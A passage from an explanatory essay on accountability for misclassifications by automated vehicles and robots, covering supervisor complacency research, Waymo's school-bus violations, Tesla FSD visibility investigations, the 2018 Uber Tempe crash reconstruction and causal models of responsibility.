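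| Was she allowed to? | Yes, unless her boss counts needless stops against her | May only be able to pick from the answers on offer | Only if she can withdraw robots without asking the sales department |
| Did the control work? | The button needs a reliable radio link | The screen needs a "can't tell" button | The robots need somewhere safe to stop |

The employee with the stop button is there and can see everything, but she may have little time to act on a misclassification. Suppose the robot approaches a man who is kneeling to tie his shoelace. It is meant to stop two metres short of a person, so she can't tell from its movements whether the software has labelled him correctly until it gets that close. At walking pace, she then has about 1.4 seconds to realise that the robot isn't stopping, press the button and wait for the brakes. If her phone displayed the man's label when the robot was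 ten metres away, she would have about seven seconds. A manufacturer that leaves out the display makes her job much harder, and she may never know that it did.

### How well people watch reliable machines

Even with enough time and information, people are not good at watching a machine that nearly always works. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 24 people steer and manage fuel by hand in a simulated cockpit while software monitored the gauges for faults. The participants were also supposed to catch any faults the software missed. They caught about 82% of these when the software's reliability changed every ten minutes, but about 33% when it stayed constant. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all of the faults the software missed.

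That last result suggests that giving supervisors no other work would help. But the sessions were short, and the software failed far more often than a robot good enough to release would. A person who sees one error a month has less reason to stay alert than someone who sees several in half an hour.

A supervisor can be looking at a hazard and still fail to intervene in time. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably on a test track for about half an hour. Then the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, and the automation didn't respond. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed, although they had their eyes on the object. The researchers had told them about the system's limitations, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The crash rate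 might be lower in real traffic, since a test track may feel safer than a road. The result still casts doubt on whether a camera that checks where drivers are looking can show that they are ready to intervene.

Remote helpers face a similar problem with rare events. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. If nearly all the delivery robot's doubtful pictures show rubbish bags, its remote helper will probably start to overlook the few that show people.

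A manufacturer can measure how often its own supervisors catch a robot's errors. Airports insert fake pictures of weapons into the images that their X-ray screeners examine, and a delivery company could mix old pictures of kneeling people into its supervisors' work. A company that hasn't run such a test shouldn't count on its supervisors in a safety calculation. If supervisors caught one error in three, the fleet's two or three failures a day would fall to one or two, and that reduction would require a supervisor for every robot.

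### Waymo's cars and the school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended (rules differ for wide roads). In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a driverless Waymo car driving around such a bus. NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation based on that one report. Over the following year, investigators found more than one reason why the cars kept passing stopped school buses.

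One possible cause is that the software did not recognise the signals. In ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo says that the Atlanta car approached at an angle from which the lights and stop sign weren't visible. If so, the perception system couldn't have detected the signals, but the driving rules still had a gap, because they let the car go round a school bus without any evidence that its signals were off.

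The recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA describes a fault in the driving rules. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. These cars had recognised the bus, since they were already yielding to it. The feature and the new prediction method may have looked harmless to the people who approved them separately.

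Waymo's engineers found this fault in October, and every affected car had new software by 17 November. The company linked 12 citations but no collisions to the fault. But CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district had counted 20 incidents by 1 December. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes a letter in which the district's lawyer wrote that, in one of the earlier incidents, a student was still in the road when the car drove past.

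The district had also asked Waymo on 20 November to keep its cars away while children were getting on and off buses, but the company refused, according to a district spokesman. Whoever made that decision was supervising the fleet and had reports of the problem, days to consider them, and the power to take the cars off the road for a few hours. However, human drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to survey data in Education Week (2026), so replacing robotaxis with ordinary cars would not have made the bus stops safe. Waymo's Safety Board looked at such rates before it decided on the recall.

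*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading children. The car's software then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied. Nobody was hurt.

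It is too early to blame the agent for the wrong answer, because the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its account doesn't cover what the agent could see, how long the agent took or what training the agent had. If the picture included the other vehicles driving past, the agent could have taken that as a sign that the signals were off. The question was also poorly designed, because it asked two things at once. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't on, so an investigator can't tell from the answer which mistake the agent made.

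Waymo's designers also decided what one person's "No" would allow the car to do. The car was already standing still, so waiting a little longer would have done almost no harm, while a wrong "No" could have led to a child's death. In such a case the software could require a second agent to agree before the car moves. A second agent, like a second sensor, helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, which is likely when two people look at the same blurred picture.

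Whether the recall fixed the problem is still in dispute. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The January incident helps explain why, since a change that stops a car from factoring in whether it is delaying the bus can't correct a wrong answer from a human supervisor in Michigan.

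Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That month the NTSB added another Austin incident to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). The absence of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and not every violation leads to a citation. The first event that Waymo traced to the faulty rule led to none. The fix did not end the violations, and it is too early to tell whether the later changes have.

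### Tesla's drivers in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on the driver to catch errors. NHTSA notes that Tesla describes FSD as partial automation that needs a fully attentive driver. The system uses only cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) opened EA26002, the current stage of an investigation into that warning software. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and investigators are looking at six more incidents. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the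 day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all such crashes, so there may be more.

A late alert is of little use at high speed. A driver travelling at 110 kilometres per hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 112 metres to stop. At the original speed, the car would cover that distance in 3.7 seconds. An alert one second before a collision leaves about 30 metres.

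The warning also depends on software classifying the view as degraded, based on examples that people collected and a threshold that people set. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, the agency asks how many of those examples showed fog, glare or dust, what the threshold is and how often the software was wrong. It also asks whether changes that reduced needless braking in poor visibility led to more missed hazards. The agency requests the studies behind a 2024 update that changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. There could be a good reason for that update, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often.

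What drivers or police say after a crash often differs from what the vehicle's records can establish. Only the first crash below is part of EA26002:

| Crash | What people said | What the vehicle's records establish |
|---|---|---|
| Rimrock, Arizona, November 2023 | Police: the sun was in the driver's eyes | Tesla reported it to NHTSA as an FSD crash; the agency has asked for the detailed logs |
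| Near Seattle, April 2024 | Driver: he was using Autopilot, an older Tesla system, and looking at his phone | The event-data recorder showed that FSD was on |
| Fairfield, California, October 2026 | Driver: he was asleep with FSD on | Nothing published so far |

A driver may be mistaken about which system was running, or may have a reason to blame the car. The Seattle driver named the wrong system in the statement reported in *Tesla driver said he was using Autopilot and looking at his phone* (Krisher, 2024). Investigators corrected this three months later from the car's data (Fortune, 2024). In Fairfield, a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a patrol car and seriously injured two officers. Investigators have not independently confirmed that FSD was on (Digital Trends, 2026).

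NHTSA asked Tesla for the number of visibility alerts in the nine EA26002 crashes, the time between the last alert and the crash, and the speed at impact, and gave it until 23 September to respond (NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026)). These details matter a great deal for judging the drivers. NHTSA writes that circumstances in the reports suggest drivers "may have been unaware" that the system could no longer see properly or that they had to intervene.

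The Arizona crash also shows a weakness in relying on a driver to supervise. The driver is supposed to see what the cameras miss, but low sun can dazzle both at once. A supervisor looking in the same direction in the same light is therefore not an independent safeguard. The driver is able and allowed to brake, but may lack the information and time to do so.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A crumple zone protects the people inside the car, whereas blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. The operator had only limited control, but was the last person who could have touched the controls. Blame can shift to the operator in this way by accident or by design.

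One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel led the operators to think a valve was closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts still stressed the operators' errors. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. The crew had little practice taking over because automation usually flew the plane.

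Elish's argument is a persuasive warning about where investigators tend to look first, but it doesn't show that operators are innocent. A supervisor who agrees to watch the road, understands what this requires and then goes to sleep has wronged the people she was supposed to protect. The company's failings don't excuse hers, since several people can be fully to blame for the same accident. The same question of blame arises for the operator in the Tempe crash, who was streaming a television show on her phone.

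The objection holds only if the supervisor accepted the task and could perform it. Accepting it requires knowing what it involves, and companies sometimes make that unclear. Tesla says on its website that FSD requires active supervision, but when its chief executive, Elon Musk, was asked whether drivers could text while using it, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". A driver who relied on that reply was still unwise, and in most states was breaking the law, but he got the idea from Musk.

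Whether the supervisor neglected the task is a separate question from whether doing it properly would have prevented the harm. If the Fairfield driver was asleep, he neglected the task, and someone awake would very likely have noticed the flares and cones. A driver who watches the road through heavy glare, gets no warning and hits a stopped car may have neglected nothing. The employee supervising the delivery robot could fall between these two cases. If she was reading messages when it clipped the kneeling man, she should answer for that, even if 1.4 seconds was too short for anyone to prevent the injury. But if it was too short, the manufacturer can't claim that her phone use caused the injury.

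### Giving supervisors a way to challenge a label

A stop button halts the robot but doesn't correct the label, so when the employee releases the button, the software may still classify the kneeling man as an obstacle. Operator contestability is a proposed duty on designers to give the supervisor a way to challenge the label itself, early enough to affect what the robot does. It has a precedent in work on professional software. *Shaping Our Tools* (Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, 2020) argues that professionals such as lawyers should be able to question and correct a system's output as well as receive an explanation of it.

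To give a supervisor a part in the decision, the delivery robot would have to display the class it is acting on, and the scores behind that choice, while there is still time to react. For the kneeling man, the screen could show "obstacle", with a note that "person" scored 0.55 and needed 0.60. The supervisor could then tap "person", and the robot would stop for the man and keep the corrected label for as long as it tracked him. The software would record the correction and send it to the team that maintains the training examples. Someone on that team would have to reply, or the supervisor would be in the same position as an annotator whose reports go unanswered.

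Supervisors can be wrong too, as the answer from Michigan shows, so it should be easier for one person to make the robot more cautious than to make it less cautious. A supervisor should be able to relabel an obstacle as a person with one tap, but relabeling a person as an obstacle should require a second opinion or a closer check with the robot's own sensors. A rule like this might have helped the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado, if it had allowed them to mark the "missile" as doubtful and wait.

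Such a duty has limits. A driver on a motorway has no time to read labels and can only brake or steer. An end-to-end model may produce no label to challenge, although its designers could still display the path it is about to take. A company could also blame its staff after every accident for not pressing the new button. To prevent that, the duty should include testing whether ordinary supervisors, late in a shift and with other work to do, correct wrong labels in time. If most of them fail, the designers still have to answer for those errors.

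## Reconstructing a misclassification after someone is harmed

Suppose the delivery robot has broken the kneeling man's wrist. The manufacturer blames the supervisor, who was reading messages. The supervisor replies that the robot gave her no time to react, and the delivery company says that it only chose the streets. An investigator can check these claims in five steps:

1. Secure the logs before anything overwrites them.
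2. Establish whether the software misclassified anything.
3. Rebuild the timeline from the first detection to the injury.
4. Trace each event in the timeline to a human decision, if there was one.
5. Work out what would have happened if a decision had been different.

Investigators can't consider whether a different threshold would have mattered until someone finds out that there was one. They can easily imagine the supervisor looking up in time, which makes it tempting to start with her and the fifth step.

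### Securing the logs

A robot with cameras and a lidar produces far more data than it can store, so it usually overwrites old recordings. If the delivery robot saves its recordings only after a hard knock, clipping someone's wrist at walking pace may not trigger a save. A routine update can also replace the software that was running when the person was hurt.

The logs should answer these questions:

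| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Raw camera and lidar data | What was really there? |
| Every detection, with the scores for all classes, including detections the software discarded | Did the software miss the object or mislabel it? |
| Each change of label, and the path predicted after it | What did the planner have to work with? |
| Planned actions, and any action the software held back | Did the robot have a reason to stop, and why didn't it? |
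| Software version, thresholds and operating limits | Which rules applied that day? |
| Whether other safety systems were on | Could something else have stopped the robot? |
| What the supervisor's screen displayed and what she did | What could she have known, and when? |

The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, shows how much investigators can establish from such records. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on Uber's logs, its cameras inside and outside the car, and the car's factory-fitted Volvo recorders. The Volvo recorders kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data, but investigators could use it to check Uber's figures for the car's motion. Investigators need some check of this kind when they depend on evidence from a company that may be at fault.

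The operator told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet that displayed information from the driving system. But the tablet's log showed no such activity, and a streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television show for the whole trip.

Recordings can also mislead people about how early a pedestrian could have been seen. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it considerably brighter than in the video from the car's forward-facing cameras. The pedestrian becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before the impact, but a police officer driving slowly towards the spot could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

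A vehicle's logs cover its last trip, not the months spent designing it. Kacianka and Pretschner (2018), in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, discuss the same crash and note that it is easiest to prove what the operator did and much harder to prove what Uber did or knew, and when. Investigators therefore also need to secure the company's documents, such as release approvals and test results, though some may never have existed. Uber said that managers occasionally checked videos of its operators, but it could not document how often because it kept a record only when someone had broken a rule.

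### Checking whether the machine classified anything

On 7 November 2023, an industrial robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, crushed a robotics company worker to death against a conveyor belt. He had come to check the robot's sensors. The Korea Times (2023) reported the next day, citing a news agency that cited the police, that the robot had apparently identified him as a box. The Asia Business Daily put the claim in its headline, *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*.

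A day later, the police described the machine differently. According to Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, the head of investigations at the local police station said it was not an advanced robot with artificial intelligence but one that "simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets". Another officer, who spoke anonymously, said the robot's sensors identify boxes and security video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the arm. He said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

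One could describe the robot as having a single class, box. On the police account, it applied that class correctly, because there was a box. It had no class for people, so it could not mistake a person for anything. Asking who had labelled its training examples would reveal little. It would be more useful to ask why the arm could move while someone was within reach, whether the man could have cut its power during the inspection, and who decided that he should test it while it was running.

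The police also said that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a machine fault, though they were still examining the machine's design. "Human error" could mean a mistake by the dead man or by whoever designed the workplace. The reports date from the first two days, so they are better evidence of what kind of machine it was than of who made the mistake.

For the delivery robot, the second step is easier because the log shows that the software labelled the kneeling man an obstacle. If it had labelled him a person, the investigator would instead look at the rules for acting on that label.

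### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system was coming towards her at about 44 mph, with one operator behind the wheel. The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Investigators at the NTSB reconstructed the rest from Uber's data:

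| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and driving along the next lane |
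| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering round it is no longer possible; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
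| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already been slowing slightly, but only because it was about to turn right at the next junction.

The software detected Herzberg in good time and kept detecting her. The wrong labels did harm mainly because they kept changing. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. It then predicted her path from the typical goal of the new class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along it. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the software predicted that she would either stay still or travel up the road beside the car.

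The software also never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. One sentence in the report gives this as the reason it never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Other passages show that the software could identify pedestrians, and might predict that one would cross mid-block if the label stayed the same long enough for it to measure the person's speed. The software never applied its rule for pedestrians to Herzberg because it never labelled her as one, but the rule would have made a correct label less useful.

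### Why the car hardly braked

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber included this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

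At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was doing 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and was 22 to 23 metres from Herzberg. The distance needed to stop from a speed *v* with constant braking *a* is

*v*² / (2*a*) = 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

The car could therefore no longer stop in time within Uber's limit. But if it had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, its speed after 22 to 23 metres would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × distance) ≈ 7 to 8 m/s

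or about 16 to 18 mph instead of 39. Most pedestrians survive a collision at that speed. Herzberg would also have had about 0.4 seconds more to get out of the way, enough for a step.

This calculation ignores the limit on how fast braking could build up. At 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than the car had left. With that limit included, the estimates for braking from 1.2 seconds before impact look like this:

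| Braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limit at the time) | 31 to 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ (Uber's limit after the crash) | About 22 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 16 to 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once (what police found the car could do on that road) | Stops a metre or two short |

The last two rows are idealised, since no brakes reach full force instantly. The second row matters most for dividing accountability. Removing the one-second delay, which looks like the obvious mistake, would have cut the impact speed by only a few miles per hour if the brakes still built up so slowly. It would have changed nothing if the software still did not brake hard for a collision it could not prevent.

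### From the timeline to the decisions

Most of the events in the timeline followed from decisions that people had made long before that evening:

| Event | Decision behind it | What people knew or could have known |
|---|---|---|
| The label kept changing | Nobody chose the individual labels, but Uber chose the classes and the way to combine the sensors | Object identification is difficult, and errors are normal in an experimental system |
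| Each change erased the tracking history | Uber's software design | Any recording in which a label changed would have shown the effect |
| The software did not expect people to cross mid-block | Uber's software design | Uber trained its operators to watch for such people, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times |
| The software held back the brakes | Uber's braking rules | Everything then depended on the operator |
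| Volvo's own emergency braking was off | Uber, with Volvo's help, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not handle commands from both | Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the one it replaced |
| There was only one operator | Uber removed the second in autumn 2017, which allowed it to run more cars | The remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet |
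| The operator was looking at her phone | The operator, against company rules | Between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule |

The operator had looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes before the impact, she looked down 23 times, the final time from six seconds until one second before it. A camera inside the car recorded all of this, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her videos.

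The investigators traced the design decisions to Uber's self-driving division but did not name the people who made them. They found that the division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, did that job as an extra duty.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department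 of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing, as contributing factors.

The board's probable cause statement doesn't mention the misclassification, which appears only in its more detailed findings. The board does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Readers can still easily mistake "probable cause" for a verdict on the operator, as critics of moral crumple zones would expect. The board investigates accidents to prevent others, and it sent its recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety regulator and an association of state motor vehicle authorities.

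### Changing one decision at a time

If the car had stopped at one more red light, Herzberg would have reached the other side before it arrived. That is true of almost any delay, and it says nothing about who should have acted differently. The useful counterfactuals are changes that someone could reasonably have made beforehand and that would have reduced the danger on other nights too. Several single changes of this kind would probably have prevented Herzberg's death:

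| Change | Probable result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watches the road | The car stops in time or hits Herzberg more slowly | The board estimates that she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react |
| Volvo's emergency braking stays on | No collision in 17 of 20 simulated variants; under 10 mph in the other three | Volvo's simulation |
| The software keeps the tracking history when a label changes | It predicts the crossing seconds earlier and brakes | Likely from the timeline, but nobody has published a test of this change alone |
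| The software labels Herzberg a pedestrian from the start | It probably predicts the crossing from her speed | The board says only that it "might" have done so |
| Herzberg uses the crosswalk | The cars on the road have a traffic signal to stop for, or at least a reason to expect her | The software did expect people to cross at crosswalks |

The board put the limit on the operator's time to notice Herzberg and react at 1.9 seconds, which looks cautious. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, 243 feet (74 metres) from where it hit her. It needed about 22 metres to stop with full braking, which left the operator some 2.6 seconds.

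Volvo had an interest in the result of its simulation. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle because nobody knew them exactly. Braking began 1.4 seconds before the original impact, when the car was doing about 43.5 mph. That is just above 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians. In the 17 successful variants, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reduced the doubt somewhat by repeating the scene on a test track with a dummy and a bicycle. A standard car of the same model either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

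Uber's own simulation is harder to interpret because it tested several changes at once. Uber ran its September 2018 software on the circumstances of the crash and found that the car would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The result shows that better software could have prevented the crash, but not which change would have been enough.

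Other changes are too uncertain to count. A second operator might have noticed Herzberg or discouraged the first from watching television, but that job had mainly been to make notes on a laptop. Regular checks of the videos would have worked only if they had caught the first operator watching television on an earlier trip. A permit system in Arizona would have helped only if officials had asked about the right things.

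Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because of real technical problems, but the changes it made after the crash are also evidence that it could have solved them earlier. When it resumed testing nine months later, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which system's brake commands took priority, so the emergency braking could stay on.

### When no single change is enough

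The usual test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. This test fails for Uber's braking rules. By the estimates above, the software could have kept the impact to 30 mph or less only if three rules had been different, so that it braked at once, braked hard even for a collision it could not avoid, and built up braking force quickly. Changing any one rule alone would have left the impact above 30 mph. Under the usual test, none of the three was a cause, although together they explain why the car hardly braked.

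A structural causal model can represent this kind of case. It consists of variables and equations, each of which determines one variable from others. Some variables, called exogenous, get their values from outside the model, and an investigator sets these from the evidence. To test a counterfactual, the investigator sets one variable to a different value, leaves the other equations unchanged and recalculates.

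For the braking rules, let *A*, *M* and *J* each be 1 if the software had the safer version of the rule and 0 if it did not. *A* stands for braking at once, *M* for braking to make a collision less severe and *J* for a quick build-up. Then

hard braking = *A* × *M* × *J*

impact above 30 mph = 1 − hard braking

In Tempe all three were 0, so there was no hard braking. Changing *A* to 1 makes no difference while *M* and *J* are 0, but if *M* and *J* were both 1, *A* would decide the outcome. Under a definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, *A* is a cause roughly because the outcome would depend on it under some change in the other circumstances. Further conditions rule out changes that would create a dependence where none really existed.

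Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on something, then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

*A*, *M* and *J* each require two other changes, so each has a degree of 1/3. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote could change the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six people who voted for the candidate has a degree of 1.

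These degrees need not add up to 1. If the model also includes the operator, and she could have braked in time, changing her behaviour alone would have prevented the outcome. Her degree is therefore 1, and the three braking rules keep their 1/3 each. If Volvo's braking could also have prevented it, the decision to switch that off has a degree of 1 as well. When several safeguards fail and any one of them could have prevented the harm, each failure has a degree of 1, however many there were.

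Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. The measure also doesn't reflect how much each party contributed. If a porch collapses under 900 pounds of rubbish dumped by one person and 100 pounds dumped by another, both people get the same degree. Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately because it depends on what someone knew or should have known.

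The number also depends on how the modeller splits the facts into variables. If the model has a single variable for "Uber's braking rules" instead of three, changing that variable alone prevents the severe impact, so its degree is 1 instead of 1/3, even though the crash is the same. Uber's lawyers would presumably prefer the three-variable model because it gives the lower degree, and the operator's lawyers would prefer the single variable.

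Chockler and Halpern find the same effect in a simpler case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. In a model that records only who threw, both children are causes and Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2. In a model that also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree is 1 and Billy's is 0. The second model is clearly better because it includes a relevant fact, but with the braking rules, neither version is wrong. Halpern and Pearl accept in *Causes and Explanations* that "ultimately, the choice of model is a subjective one". Halpern (2014) adds in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that what people regard as normal influences their judgements about causes. That may be one reason an operator watching television stands out more than a line of code that had worked the same way on every earlier trip.

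### A causal model of the Tempe crash

Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, built a small model of the crash with three parties who might have to answer for it: Uber, Volvo and the operator. Each can act through the car's equipment. If the software, Volvo's emergency brake or the operator takes evasive action, there is no collision. Every variable is either true or false. Kacianka and Pretschner compare three ways to design the car:

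| Design | What can change the car's path | Is the operator a possible cause? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can take over | Software, emergency brake, operator | Yes |
| The operator's commands go through the software | Software (on Uber's or the operator's command), emergency brake | Yes, but her influence is hard to separate from Uber's |
| The operator has no influence | Software, emergency brake | No |

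The car in Tempe had the first design. In that design, the car hits the pedestrian if nobody acts but not if the operator alone acts, so she is a possible cause. In the third design, the car hits the pedestrian whatever she does, so she cannot be accountable for the collision. Kacianka and Pretschner find the third design the clearest because it leaves only Uber accountable. They add that companies may prefer to keep a human involved, since the system can then make wrong decisions "without clear accountability of the manufacturer".

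Volvo's place in the model is less clear. Kacianka and Pretschner rule it out as a cause at one point because Uber could always disable the emergency brake. But when they work through the crash, they set the variables for Uber, Volvo and the operator to false. Under their equations, Volvo could then have prevented the collision by enabling its brake. This makes Volvo a possible cause, although in reality it had supplied a working system that was off whenever Uber's system was driving.

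The problem is that the model uses one variable for two of Uber's decisions, what its software did and whether Volvo's brake was on. With separate variables, the model can represent what happened. Volvo's system worked, but Uber's design kept it off, and neither Uber's software nor the operator braked. Changing either of Uber's decisions prevents the collision, and so does changing the operator's behaviour. Volvo is no longer a cause, unless the modeller also adds its decision to help Uber switch the system off.

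*Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (2020) presents another model of the same crash, structured as an organisation in which one party gives instructions and others carry them out. In this model, Uber is unambiguously accountable because changing its decisions changes everything that follows from them. None of these models includes the discarded tracking history, the removal of the second operator or the managers who seldom checked the videos, so none can be used to trace accountability to the people involved in those parts of the case.

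An investigator can deal with this by circulating the list of variables before calculating anything, so that each party can object to what is missing. The investigator can also try several reasonable models and see which results stay the same. In the Tempe crash, the operator and Uber's software remain causes in every model that includes them and gives the operator working brakes, while Volvo's role depends on the details of the model.

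Causal models also show which records to keep. In Kacianka and Pretschner's model, Uber influences both the software and the emergency brake. An investigator who wants to know what difference the software made must therefore know whether the emergency brake was switched on. Otherwise, a failure of one could be mistaken for a failure of the other. If a variable has no influence on the outcome, the company has a reason not to record it, and leaving it out can protect the privacy of people on the street.

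The delivery robot's investigator must decide whether to draw an arrow in the model from the supervisor to the robot's movement. In Tempe the evidence supports one, because an attentive operator would have had about two seconds or more to react. The delivery robot's supervisor had only 1.4 seconds. The investigator can test whether that was enough by asking several supervisors to watch the robot approach a dummy and stop the robot as soon as they notice something wrong. If none of them stops it in time, the arrow doesn't belong in the model.

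## Judging who is morally responsible

Suppose the tests with the dummy show that no supervisor could have stopped the delivery robot in time. The investigator then removes the supervisor from the causal model and keeps the engineer who set the threshold at 0.60. His decision contributed to the kneeling man's broken wrist, but people often cause harm innocently, so the investigator still has to ask whether he deserves blame.

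Moral responsibility is not very hard to judge in the case of the kneeling man. The robot's threshold was set as if missing a person were less serious than stopping for nothing, and an afternoon of testing with a dummy in various postures would have exposed the problem.

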